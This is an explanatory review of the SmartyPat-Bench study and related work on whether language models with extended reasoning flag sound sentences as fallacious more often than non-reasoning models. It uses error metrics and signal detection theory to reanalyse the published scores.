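# Do reasoning models see fallacies that are not there? Extended reasoning and false positives in fallacy detection

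## What fallacy detection asks of a model, and how its errors are counted

A fallacy is a pattern of argument in which the reasons given do not support the conclusion, though they may appear to. Philosophers have catalogued fallacies since Aristotle, and computer scientists have more recently collected examples from political debates, Reddit threads and classroom quizzes to test whether software can recognise them. That software is now usually a language model. Someone pastes in an argument and asks the model whether it holds up.

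A model can miss a fallacy that is there, or report one that is not. In *Socrates or Smartypants*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to reason at length tend to make the second error more often than models that answer at once, and attributed this to overanalysis. How much this result means depends on what counts as a fallacy and how one counts the errors.

### Valid, sound and fallacious arguments

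A deductive argument is valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A valid argument can still have absurd premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. If the first two claims were true, the third would have to be true. An argument is sound when it is valid and its premises are true, as in "All humans are mortal, Socrates is human, so Socrates is mortal."

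*Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) describes formal fallacies as breaking the rules of logical structure regardless of content. "All basketballs are round; the Earth is round; so the Earth is a basketball" is a formal fallacy. An argument can have the same fault even when its conclusion is true, as in "All popes live at the Vatican; John Paul II lives at the Vatican; so John Paul II is a pope," because people who aren't popes could live there too. Informal fallacies go wrong in what the words mean or leave out. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that merges several earlier fallacy collections, gives the example "You must either support my presidential candidacy or be against America!" This is a false dilemma, and a reader has to know that other options exist to spot it, since the "either/or" wording doesn't show that.

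Defining a fallacy as an invalid argument that looks valid is both too narrow and too wide, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* explains. It is too narrow because an argument that assumes its own conclusion is valid (any claim follows from itself), yet textbooks list it as a fallacy. It is too wide because many good arguments are not valid. "The bus has been late every morning this month, so it will probably be late tomorrow" is reasonable, even though its premise could be true and its conclusion false. Helwe and colleagues define a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. Taken literally, this would make the bus argument a fallacy, but in practice their annotators applied a much less strict test, matching each suspect passage to a template for a named fallacy.

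The philosopher Douglas Walton proposed a looser condition, that the argument seems to meet some standard of correctness but falls short of it. The standard varies with the kind of conversation. This condition fits everyday argument better but leaves more to judgement. Researchers working on detection also use "sound" loosely, for any text without a fallacy, whether or not it is valid, and "sound text" has that meaning below.

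Whether an appeal to authority is fallacious can depend on facts outside the text. Take the sentence "Maria Lind says the ice sheet is losing mass, so it probably is." This is a decent argument if Lind is a glaciologist reporting on her own field, but a fallacious appeal to authority if she hosts a talk show. Walton (2005), in *Justification of Argument Schemes*, observed that logicians traditionally classed argument from expert opinion as a fallacy, although it is often reasonable and merely fallible. He treats it as a scheme, a reusable pattern of inference, and each scheme comes with critical questions. For expert opinion, these include whether the person really is an expert in the subject and whether they made the claim in a professional capacity. If the answer to both is yes, there is a presumption in favour of the conclusion, which later information can still overturn. If either answer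 is no, the presumption is removed.

A detector that relies on phrases like "experts say" will flag sound appeals to authority as well as fallacious ones. Researchers call a sound argument with fallacy-like wording a hard negative.

### Detection and categorisation

Detection means deciding whether a text contains any fallacy, and categorisation means naming which one. MAFALDA treats them as different levels of the same task. Level 0 is a yes/no label, and Level 2 is a choice among more than twenty specific fallacies.

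People and models can recognize that an argument is fallacious yet disagree about which fallacy it commits. Helwe and colleagues discuss an argument that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one. Readers who agree that this argument is bad could defend either of two names for it. One reader may call it false causality, on the ground that the two results are unrelated. Another may call it causal oversimplification, since a past win brings some visibility but is only one factor among many.

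A model can also be good at naming fallacies but poor at judging whether an argument is fallacious. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, trained a small classifier to sort comments on news articles into eight fallacy types plus "none". In 76.9% of its errors on fallacious comments, it answered "none" rather than naming the wrong fallacy. Detecting a fallacy requires judging whether an argument uses its scheme properly. Being able to recognise the scheme, for example by telling an appeal to authority from a slippery slope, is weak evidence that a model can do this.

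### What a reasoning model does differently

A language model generates text piece by piece, with each piece depending on what came before. When asked whether an argument is fallacious, a non-reasoning model starts its answer immediately. Researchers found that such models did better on multi-step problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. A reasoning model does this without the prompt because its developers trained it to write a long chain of reasoning before every answer. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that usually special markers separate the reasoning from the final response, and the interface hides the reasoning or shows it in its own panel.

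Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, so nobody has to specify what good reasoning looks like. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports that rewarding only the final answer was enough to produce backtracking, self-questioning and the exploration of alternative solutions. Commercial training is more complicated. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which documents one of the first openly released reasoning models, describes four stages: training on thousands of examples of human-style thinking, reinforcement learning, a round of training on both reasoning and ordinary tasks, and more reinforcement learning aimed partly at helpfulness and harmlessness.

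All this should help with detecting fallacies. Checking an argument means finding its premises, including the unstated ones, and looking for a case in which they are true and the conclusion is false. A model that must answer immediately has little room to do this. Ku's experiment offers some support. Ku tested two 2025 models, with and without reasoning, on 633 logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. These questions are built on short arguments. GPT-5 scored 99.1% with reasoning and 95.3% without, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9% and 94.0%. Reasoning corrected 26 of GPT-5's answers and made 2 correct ones wrong. For Claude Opus 4, it corrected 28 and made 3 wrong.

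This is good evidence that extended reasoning helps models analyse arguments, but weaker evidence about detection. LSAT questions specify what to look for, such as a missing assumption, and guarantee that one of the five options is right. A model therefore never has to decide whether there is anything to find, which is the decision that produces false positives. Ku also tested two small models that had already been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Both wrote full reasoning chains in the same format but scored below 64%, so writing out a chain does not guarantee that the reasoning is good.

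### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector gives a yes/no verdict on 200 texts, half of them fallacious. There are four possible outcomes, shown here with invented counts.

| | Flagged as fallacious | Passed as sound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fallacious texts | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) |
| 100 sound texts | 40 (false positives) | 60 (true negatives) |

Four measures follow from the table:

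- The false-positive rate is the share of sound texts that the detector flags: 40/100, or 40%.
- Recall is the share of fallacious texts that it flags: 90/100, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are fallacious: 90/130, or about 69%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × (0.69 × 0.90) / (0.69 + 0.90), or about 0.78.

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector cannot get a high F1 if either precision or recall is very low. On a balanced set, however, it can get a respectable F1 by flagging every text without reading any. Flagging all 200 texts gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, so F1 is 2 × (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67. The score is this high even though every sound text is wrongly flagged, because the formula does not include true negatives.

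Precision and F1 also depend on the proportion of fallacious texts, whereas recall and the false-positive rate do not. Suppose the detector in the table, with the same recall and false-positive rate, were given 10 fallacious texts and 100 sound ones, a mix perhaps closer to what an editor would meet. It would flag 9 fallacious texts and 40 sound ones, so its precision would fall to 18% and its F1 to about 0.31.

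The false-positive rate also has a weakness. Some non-fallacious texts are much easier to classify correctly than others, and a low rate on easy texts is little reassurance. Singh and colleagues had two annotators review 183 texts from the "valid" or "none" classes of four benchmarks, and only 3 were sound arguments built on the same scheme as one of the fallacies. The rest were mostly fragments, off-topic remarks, and arguments that resemble no fallacy on the list. Their classifier flagged 16.6% of the non-fallacious comments that came with its benchmark, but 58.9% of the hard negatives they constructed to match the fallacies. They warn against reading the second figure as the rate to expect in actual use, since it depends on how they generated the texts.

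A false positive is a disagreement between a detector and whoever labeled the text as sound, and that person can be wrong. Helwe and colleagues re-annotated 200 texts from earlier datasets. Of the 71 originally labeled non-fallacious, some contained fallacies, because the earlier annotators had checked for one specific fallacy at a time and passed texts that contained a different one. A model that flagged such a text would have scored a false positive under the old label and a true positive under the new one. People also don't agree very well on the labels. Four volunteers who annotated 20 of the texts averaged an F1 of 0.75 against the benchmark's labels for whether a passage was fallacious, and 0.19 for which fallacy it was.

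### Sensitivity and threshold

A detector may have a 40% false-positive rate because it cannot tell sound texts from fallacious ones, or because it tells them apart fairly well but flags too readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates these two causes.

The theory treats a detector as if it gave every text a suspicion score and flagged those above some threshold. Fallacious texts score higher on average, but the two groups' scores overlap. Sensitivity is how far apart the groups' scores are, usually measured by d′, the distance between their averages in standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, d′ equals z(recall) − z(false-positive rate), where z converts a proportion into its position on a standard bell curve. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive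 rate but does not change d′.

Here is the detector from the table above beside three other invented ones, all on the same balanced set.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags readily (the example above) | 90% | 40% | 0.78 | 1.53 |
| Flags sparingly | 60% | 10% | 0.71 | 1.53 |
| Separates badly | 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0 |

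The ready flagger and the sparing flagger are equally good at telling the classes apart, and each classifies 150 of the 200 texts correctly. The ready flagger has a higher F1 only because of where its threshold is set. The bad separator has the same false-positive rate as the ready flagger, but for a different reason. Despite having some ability to discriminate, it has a lower F1 than the detector that flags everything, which has none. Identifying a detector's fault requires both recall and the false-positive rate, since neither F1 nor the false-positive rate is enough alone.

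A user can often correct a bad threshold, for instance by telling the model to flag only clear cases, but such an instruction won't improve the model's ability to tell fallacious arguments from sound ones.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could identify corrupted citations in court opinions and briefs. Adding instructions to the prompt raised recall on the hard cases, but it also raised the false-positive rate by between 1.0 and 24.7 percentage points, which looks like a shift in the models' threshold. The paper concludes that the change made the models "more skeptical overall, not more selective". A rise in both rates does not rule out a change in sensitivity as well, which one could check by computing d′ with and without the added instructions.

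Extended reasoning could therefore change a model's sensitivity to fallacies, its threshold for reporting one, or neither. If it lowers the threshold, recall and false positives should rise together, except that a model which already catches nearly every fallacy has no recall left to gain and will show only the extra false positives. If it reduces sensitivity, false positives should rise with no gain in recall, even where there is room for one. It may also change neither, because a reasoning model from one company and a non-reasoning model from another differ in their training data and in many other ways, any of which could produce the gap between them. A cleaner comparison uses the same model with reasoning switched on and off. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a study of the benefits and drawbacks of reasoning across different tasks, points out that Qwen3, a family of openly released models,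 has a built-in switch for this.

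## The SmartyPat experiment: nine models judge jokes and ordinary sentences

The claim that reasoning models find too many fallacies comes from tests on SmartyPat-Bench, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues first posted in April 2025. The AI conference AAAI published a shorter version of the study in 2026. Nine language models judged 502 jokes, which counted as fallacious, and 502 ordinary web sentences, which counted as sound. Two non-reasoning models, DeepSeek V3 and Grok-2, scored highest.

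### Jokes from Reddit, sentences from the web

The jokes are posts from r/ShittyAskScience, a Reddit forum where people ask deliberately stupid science questions. Xu and colleagues wanted fallacies that were harder to spot than those in the student quiz questions used in earlier benchmarks. Researchers had already tested language models on posts from a similar Chinese forum, ruozhiba, but Xu and colleagues thought translating those posts into English lost too much context.

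The researchers started from an archive of 251,052 posts, removed offensive ones by keyword, and kept the 2,500 with the most upvotes. Two annotators read these and chose the posts that contained a fallacy and were fit to publish, which left 502. Two authors independently labeled each post with every fallacy that applied from a list of fourteen, then settled disagreements by discussion. Five of the fourteen fallacies account for 91% of the labels.

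| Fallacy | Share of labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | 35% | How Edison thought of the lightbulb with no lightbulb to light up over his head |
| Equivocation (using one word in two senses) | 30% | "If smoking is so bad for you, how come it cures salmon?" |
| False analogy | 14% | "If coconuts have hair and produce milk, why aren't they mammals?" |
| Nominal fallacy (taking a figure of speech literally) | 6% | How the world can fail to revolve around someone who is his father's "sun" |
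| Contextomy (taking a saying out of context) | 5% | "If I continue eating an apple a day, will I never get my PhD?" |

The list of fourteen fallacies doesn't include appeal to authority, personal attack, slippery slope or straw man, which someone checking a newspaper column would probably look for first. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how well models detect them.

A joke question also states no conclusion, so it is not quite an argument. For their analysis, Xu and colleagues rewrote each one by hand in the form (p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ pₙ) → q, meaning "if all the premises hold, the conclusion follows". The question "Why do meteors always land in craters?" became "Since we always find meteors in craters, therefore craters cause meteors." Its label is "wrong direction" because it treats an effect as a cause.

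This rewriting takes some interpretation. The original question presupposes that the crater was there first, but it doesn't say that craters cause meteors. One could equally write "Since meteors always land in craters, meteors must be aiming for them", which is a different mistake. The person who posted the question makes neither mistake. The joke depends on readers seeing what is wrong with it, and ranking posts by upvotes favours those where many readers did. It would be surprising if a capable language model missed the flaw in many of these posts.

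The sound texts come from C4 and FineWeb, two very large collections of web text used to train language models. Xu and colleagues hand-picked 502 logically correct sentences, matching them in length to the Reddit posts, and named the set Benign-Bench. They do not report how well annotators agreed that these sentences were sound.

### Generating more fallacies with Prolog

Three fallacy types account for nearly 80% of the labels on the Reddit posts, while several others have fewer than ten examples each. To get a more even spread, Xu and colleagues built a generator called SmartyPat, which uses the programming language Prolog. A Prolog programmer writes down facts and rules, and Prolog works out what follows from them. For example, Prolog can infer that Ann is Cal's grandparent from the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cal's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent.

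For each of eleven fallacies, they wrote a rule describing a situation in which someone could commit it. The rule for the fallacy of composition has three conditions:

- A part has some property (a chimney survives fire).
- The part belongs to a whole (the chimney is part of a building).
- The whole lacks the property (the building does not survive fire).

Concluding that the building will survive because its chimney will is an example of the fallacy. Improper transposition means reasoning backwards from "A implies B" to "B implies A". The rule for it applies when two unrelated causes have the same effect. For example, rain and sprinklers both wet the ground, and neither causes the other, so wet ground doesn't show that it rained.

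To generate new sentences, a language model, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, first reads a rule with some example facts and writes twenty new sets of facts. Prolog keeps the sets that satisfy the rule, and Claude turns each of these into a sentence in the style of the rewritten jokes. The result is an augmented set of 220 fallacious sentences, twenty for each of eleven types. Xu and colleagues left out equivocation, nominal fallacy and false dilemma because asking the model directly for examples already worked well.

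GPT-4o graded the sentences from 0 to 3 on how well they showed the intended fallacy. SmartyPat's average scores ranged from 2.83 to 3.00 depending on the fallacy, compared with 1.78 to 2.60 for sentences Claude wrote from only a definition and examples. Human annotators who labeled SmartyPat's sentences agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect).

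Prolog checks whether the facts fit the rule, but it can't check whether they are true. One of the paper's examples is about brushing one's teeth for 14 minutes once a week instead of 2 minutes a day. The facts supplied to Prolog include the claim that a single 14-minute brushing gives a week of dental health, which is what a person committing the fallacy would wrongly believe. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some generated facts may not fit their rules, so the labels may not be fully reliable. This probably matters little for false positives, which depend on the sound sentences.

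### The scores and the overanalysis explanation

Three of the nine models count as reasoning models: DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's o3-mini, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 with extended thinking on. The other six are DeepSeek V3, xAI's Grok-2, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5, and Claude 3.7 with extended thinking off.

On the jokes and web sentences, Xu and colleagues report F1 scores from 0.934 for DeepSeek V3 to about 0.845 for LLaMA 3.1. All nine models caught almost all the fallacies, so the differences in F1 come almost entirely from false positives. They report that reasoning models were generally more prone to false positives.

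According to Xu and colleagues, reasoning models find fallacies in ordinary sentences because they overanalyse, applying too strict a standard for what counts as logically sound. For example, one sentence advised beginners that "it is best to begin with a flat board". Claude 3.7 flagged this as an accident fallacy, the mistake of applying a general rule where an exception should be made, on the grounds that the advice was too general. Xu and colleagues suggest that such errors reflect a kind of confirmation bias, in which a model asked about fallacies assumes there must be one.

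Overanalysis is a plausible description of the flat-board error, but it's unclear whether extended reasoning contributed to it. The paper uses "Claude 3.7" to mean the non-reasoning version in its list of models, but gives "Claude 3.7" as an example of a reasoning model when discussing the results. The one published example of overanalysis may therefore come from a model that wasn't using extended reasoning.

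The models also had to explain every verdict, so Xu and colleagues could have run a more direct test by counting how many false positives rested on an overly strict standard and comparing reasoning with non-reasoning models. The paper reports no such count. It also doesn't report how long each model reasoned, although the abstract says that "excessive reasoning steps hinder fallacy detection accuracy". The results section makes the weaker claim that reasoning models did not outperform non-reasoning ones. The conclusion makes a third claim, that the "stronger" models are the ones that overanalyse.

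### Deriving the false-positive rates

The conference version prints F1 scores for the nine models without the false-positive rates behind them, but one can work these out approximately. F1 can be written as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of true positives, FP false positives and FN false negatives. If a model flags all 502 fallacious posts, TP is 502 and FN is 0, so:

F1 = 1004 / (1004 + FP)

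FP = 1004 × (1/F1 − 1)

For DeepSeek V3, this gives 1004 × (1/0.934 − 1), or about 71 false positives among the 502 sound sentences, a rate of 14%. The rates in the last column below are calculated the same way from the F1 scores that Xu and colleagues report, and do not appear in the paper.

| Model | Extended reasoning | F1, Reddit set | F1, augmented set | Derived false-positive rate, Reddit set |
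|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 0.934 | 0.957 | 14% |
| Grok-2 | No | 0.921 | 0.938 | 17% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 0.891 | 0.904 | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 | No | 0.873 | 0.887 | 29% |
| Claude 3.7, extended thinking | Yes | 0.863 | 0.868 | 32% |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.857 | 0.864 | 33% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 0.850 | 0.858 | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 | No | 0.847 | 0.858 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | No | 0.845 | 0.859 | 37% |

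Some scores in the bottom four rows may belong to the neighbouring model. According to its caption, the published chart lists the models in descending order of F1, but the printed scores run 0.850 for R1, 0.857 for GPT-4o, 0.845 for LLaMA 3.1 and 0.847 for Claude 3.5. Swapping R1 with GPT-4o, or LLaMA 3.1 with Claude 3.5, would change each rate by at most two percentage points and wouldn't affect the comparisons below.

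If a model missed some fallacies, its derived rate is also a slight overestimate, because the misses would account for part of its F1 shortfall. Ten misses out of 502 would lower the rate by two to three points.

The same calculation isn't possible for the augmented set because the paper doesn't state how many sound sentences accompanied the 220 generated ones. The models rank in nearly the same order on this set, but this only weakly confirms the result on false positives because the sound sentences in both tests came from Benign-Bench. A model that flagged many of them in one test would be expected to do so in the other.

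All of these rates are high for such ordinary text. Even DeepSeek V3 flagged about one sound sentence in seven, and four models flagged at least a third. The benchmark therefore provides evidence that language models of early 2025 over-reported fallacies, at least with this prompt, but much weaker evidence that extended reasoning made this worse.

### Comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models

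The three reasoning models rank third, fifth and seventh out of nine by F1, for an average rank in the exact middle. Their derived false-positive rates average 30.5%, compared with 27.8% for the non-reasoning models. That small gap reverses without DeepSeek V3 and Grok-2, because the other four non-reasoning models average about 34%.

Xu and colleagues are right that the top two models are non-reasoning ones. But they also write that non-reasoning models "consistently outperform" reasoning models, and they name o3-mini among the reasoning models that did worse, although it scored higher than four of the six non-reasoning models. Three of those non-reasoning models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and LLaMA 3.1, are at or near the bottom of the table. The claim that stronger models overanalyse doesn't fit the results well either, since Claude 3.7 flagged fewer sound sentences as fallacious than its predecessor,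 Claude 3.5.

Group averages mix models from five companies. Three of the companies supplied both a reasoning and a non-reasoning model, so comparing the two within each company is somewhat better. In the table below, a positive change means the reasoning model flagged more sound sentences. The margins are approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the derived rates as if each model had judged a separate sample of 502 sentences.

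| Company | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning | Change in false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3: 14% | R1: 35% | +21 points (±5) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7: 29% | Claude 3.7, extended thinking: 32% | +3 points (±6) |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 33% | o3-mini: 24% | −9 points (±6) |

One pair supports the overanalysis claim, one goes against it and one shows no clear difference. The Anthropic pair deserves the most weight because it compares the same model with extended thinking on and off. Extended thinking raised the number of false positives from roughly 146 to 159, an increase within sampling error. Both versions judged the same sentences, so a paired test could be more sensitive. The difference would be statistically significant on that test if the versions disagreed on fewer than about 45 of the sound sentences, but the paper gives only overall scores, not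 the number of disagreements. Even if the effect is real, it is small compared with the 23-point gap between the best and worst non-reasoning models.

The DeepSeek result is too large to be chance. R1 and V3 started from the same base model, so extended reasoning is a plausible cause, but DeepSeek also trained them differently in other ways. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o are separate models and even less closely matched. It would be inconsistent to attribute R1's extra false positives to reasoning but o3-mini's lower rate to other differences.

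Even for DeepSeek, the scores don't show whether R1 was worse at telling sound texts from fallacious ones or just flagged more readily. If each model missed one fallacy, V3's d′ would be about 4.0 and R1's about 3.3, so R1 would have lower sensitivity. If V3 missed ten and R1 missed one, V3 would have a recall of 98.0% and a false-positive rate of 12%, and R1 a recall of 99.8% and a false-positive rate of 35%. Their d′ values would then be almost identical, at about 3.2 and 3.3, and the whole gap in false positives would come from the threshold. Both scenarios fit the description "near-zero" misses. When recall is this close to 100%, a handful of texts can change the answer, so settling the question would require a harder set of fallacies.

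### Do reasoning models list more fallacies?

If extended reasoning leads a model to read extra flaws into a text, reasoning models should also list more fallacies per text. In the extended version of their paper, Xu and colleagues give the total number of fallacy labels each model produced on SmartyPat-Bench.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Fallacy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7, extended thinking | Yes | 1,836 |
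| Claude 3.7 | No | 1,510 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | No | 1,465 |
| Claude 3.5 | No | 1,416 |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 1,414 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 1,405 |
| GPT-4o | No | 1,382 |
| Grok-2 | No | 1,294 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 1,139 |

The reasoning models come first, sixth and last. Within the pairs, extended thinking increased Claude 3.7's total by 22%, R1 and V3 were almost equal, and o3-mini produced 18% fewer labels than GPT-4o. The Claude result is what one would expect from overanalysis. This increase and the small rise in false positives suggest that extended thinking may have made Claude 3.7 slightly more likely to report fallacies. The other two pairs don't show the same pattern.

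Models with similar label counts can also differ in false positives. R1 produced about as many labels as V3 but flagged around two and a half times as many sound sentences, so how many flaws a model lists in a bad joke is evidently a poor guide to how often it finds one in a harmless sentence.

Every model listed more fallacies than the human annotators did. The annotators assigned 621 labels to the 502 posts, or about 1.2 per post. If the models' totals cover the same posts, o3-mini averaged 2.3 and Claude 3.7 with extended thinking 3.7. The prompt asked for all applicable fallacies, however, and the fourteen categories overlap, so some of the extra labels may be defensible. (On the separate task of naming the right fallacy, Xu and colleagues report that reasoning models generally did better.)

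### The prompt told the models that the sentences had errors

The prompt, which Xu and colleagues print in full, first tells the model that it is an expert in logic. It then defines the fourteen "logic errors" and continues: "Given sentences with logical errors, reflect on them and deal with them as required." After this instruction, it presents the text and asks for the original sentence, a yes or no on whether it contains a logical error, a ranked list of all applicable fallacies, and an explanation.

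The prompt described the sentences as having logical errors, which was false for the 502 sound ones. Xu and colleagues attribute the false positives to models assuming that a fallacy must be present, but some of this apparent confirmation bias may come from models accepting the prompt's description. No model did so consistently, since even the least accurate flagged only about 37% of the sound sentences.

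All nine models received the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain the differences between them, but it may have affected some models more than others. A reasoning model has more opportunity to look for the error it was told about, but also to notice that the sentence is harmless and the instruction mistaken. Rerunning the experiment with a neutral question, such as "Does this text contain a logical error? It may not", would show how much the wording mattered and for which models. The effect could be large, since added instructions sometimes raised false-positive rates sharply in the court-citation study described earlier.

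Some of the definitions also make false positives more likely. "False premise" covers any argument based on an unfounded or unreasonable assumption. Web text is full of unsupported assertions, and a model could reasonably decide that some of them fit. It is hard to tell without reading the sentences whether the model is overanalyzing them or correctly applying a very broad definition.

The answer format does help the comparison in one way, because it puts the yes or no before the explanation. A non-reasoning model following the format had to give its verdict before writing any analysis. If the explanation had come first, the non-reasoning models would have done a short version of what the reasoning models do, and the two groups would have been harder to distinguish.

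### What the sound sentences can test

The flat-board sentence is advice with no supporting reasons, so it contains no inference for a model to check. A model told to expect an error can only challenge the claim itself, for instance on whether a flat board is best for every beginner, which is closer to fact-checking than to detecting fallacies.

Many other sentences in Benign-Bench are probably like this, because web text consists largely of descriptions, instructions and advertising, and Xu and colleagues selected sentences for correctness and length without requiring them to contain an argument. In four other benchmarks that Singh and colleagues audited, between 3% and 65% of the sampled non-fallacious texts were not arguments. SmartyPat-Bench was not among the four, and nobody has published a similar breakdown for it.

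A model's tendency to flag non-arguments may not predict how it treats real arguments. With a real argument, a reasoning model can check whether the premises support the conclusion, and extended reasoning might well help with that. R1's extra false positives could be mostly confined to sentences that contain no argument.

The two halves of the benchmark also differ in style, since the fallacious half comes from a single joke forum and the sound half from general web pages. The paper doesn't make clear whether the models saw the jokes as the original questions or in their rewritten "since … therefore" form. In either case, a model could probably tell most jokes from most web sentences by their wording alone, which helps explain why the models missed so few fallacies. Low error rates on this benchmark therefore wouldn't show that a model can recognise a good argument that resembles a bad one.

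A better test would include hard negatives, which are non-fallacious arguments that resemble fallacies, such as a sound appeal to a relevant expert. These can cause false positives even without extended reasoning. *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026) attributes much over-flagging to detectors' reliance on surface cues. Touché 2026, a shared task in which research teams test their systems on the same data, took a step towards a better test by including non-fallacious arguments whose reasoning pattern resembles a particular fallacy, according to Singh and colleagues.

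Labeling errors could also bias the comparison. If 25 of the 502 sentences labeled sound actually contained a fallacy, a model that correctly flagged them all would have a false-positive rate five points higher than an otherwise identical model that missed them. Such errors would therefore penalise careful reading, which is supposed to be the strength of reasoning models. Five points would not explain the gap between R1 and V3, but it is more than the difference between Claude 3.7 with and without extended thinking.

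### No retest on newer models

All nine models predate the study's first posting in April 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones. Nobody appears to have published a retest of SmartyPat-Bench on models from late 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Label Over Logic?* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the logical accuracy of fallacious and non-fallacious comments. The models were consistently confident in their ratings, even for fallacious comments. But the study used different texts and asked for ratings instead of yes/no verdicts, so we can't tell from its results whether newer reasoning models still flag sentences like the flat-board one.

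## Whether reasoning helps to name a fallacy

Xu and colleagues also tested how well the nine models could name the fallacy in a text. They conclude that the reasoning models are "better suited for fallacy classification", even though they found these models no better at detection. All three reasoning models beat their non-reasoning counterparts on the Reddit jokes. But the scoring method penalises long answers heavily, and much of the advantage disappears when one counts only how many of the right labels each model found.

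### SmartyPat's ranked score

The label in position i of a model's ranked list earns 1/i points if the human annotators also chose it, and loses 1/i points if they did not. Suppose the annotators gave a joke one label, equivocation, and two models answer as follows:

- "Equivocation, false premise" scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.
- "Equivocation, false premise, false analogy, nominal fallacy, contextomy" scores 1 − 1/2 − 1/3 − 1/4 − 1/5 = −0.28.

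Both models put the right answer first, but the second model scores below zero, the score for an empty list.

The totals for the three pairs are below. Higher is better, so −8 beats −126.

| Company | Model | Extended reasoning | Score, Reddit set | Score, augmented set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3-mini | Yes | −8 | −9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | No | −126 | −13 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Yes | −129 | −56 |
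| DeepSeek | V3 | No | −174 | −81 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7, extended thinking | Yes | −236 | −89 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 | No | −254 | −62 |

On the Reddit set, the reasoning model does better than the non-reasoning model in all three pairs. On the augmented set, the non-reasoning model does better in the Anthropic pair, which is the closest comparison of the three.

The ranking is a poor measure of how well models identify fallacies, because a program that gave the same answer to every joke could place near the top. All nine models have negative totals, so a program that named no fallacies would have come first. The annotators labeled 218 of the 502 jokes "false premise", so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 218 − 284 = −66. Among the nine models, only o3-mini scored higher.

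Grok-2, a non-reasoning model, came second on the Reddit set with −86. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its short lists, which incur fewer penalties. The same explanation applies to o3-mini, which gave the fewest labels. GPT-4o listed about 230 more wrong labels than o3-mini, based on the hit rates discussed below. Each wrong label loses half a point if listed second and a third of a point if listed third, so these could account for roughly 75 to 115 of the 118 points between the two models. Holding back doubtful labels is useful in a critic, but it is a different skill from recognising which fallacy a text commits.

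### How many of the right labels did each model find?

The extended version of the study also reports, for each fallacy, how often each model's list included the annotators' label, regardless of its position or what else was on the list. The table below combines these hit rates, weighting each fallacy by how often it occurs, so the Reddit figures do not appear in the paper.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Hit rate, Reddit set | Hit rate, augmented set |
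|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Yes | 57% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | No | 59% | 87% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 70% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 68% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7, extended thinking | Yes | 74% | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 | No | 60% | 79% |

By this measure, only the Anthropic pair shows a clear benefit from reasoning, and only on the Reddit set. Most of that gain came from false premise and equivocation, the two most common labels. Claude 3.7 also listed more labels with extended thinking, which gave it more chances to include the right one. About a quarter of its labels were correct with or without extended thinking, however, so the extra labels did include correct ones.

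On the augmented set, no reasoning model did better than its non-reasoning counterpart. Most of the 12-point gap between OpenAI's two models comes from one fallacy, "improper distribution or addition" (the toothbrushing mistake from the previous section). GPT-4o named it in all twenty of the examples that contained it, while o3-mini named it in two.

Hit rates favor longer answers, because a model could get 100% by listing all fourteen fallacies every time, while the ranked score favors shorter ones. Compared with GPT-4o, o3-mini does much better on the ranked score but slightly worse on hit rate, which suggests that its main advantage is giving shorter answers. The evidence that extended reasoning improves naming comes mostly from Claude 3.7's results on the jokes.

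### Naming fallacies in quiz questions

A test with one correct label per text avoids the problem of list length. Papadopulos and colleagues ran one on two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, and four non-reasoning models. They used 299 examples from LOGIC, a collection of 2,449 short texts, mostly from educational quiz sites, each containing one of thirteen classes of fallacy.

Given only the list of fallacy names, o4-mini got 61.7% right, and R1 and GPT-4o both got 62.7%. The one-point difference is three texts, so the three models did about equally well. The other three non-reasoning models scored between 55.8% and 60.5%, but they are also smaller or cheaper, which alone could explain their lower scores.

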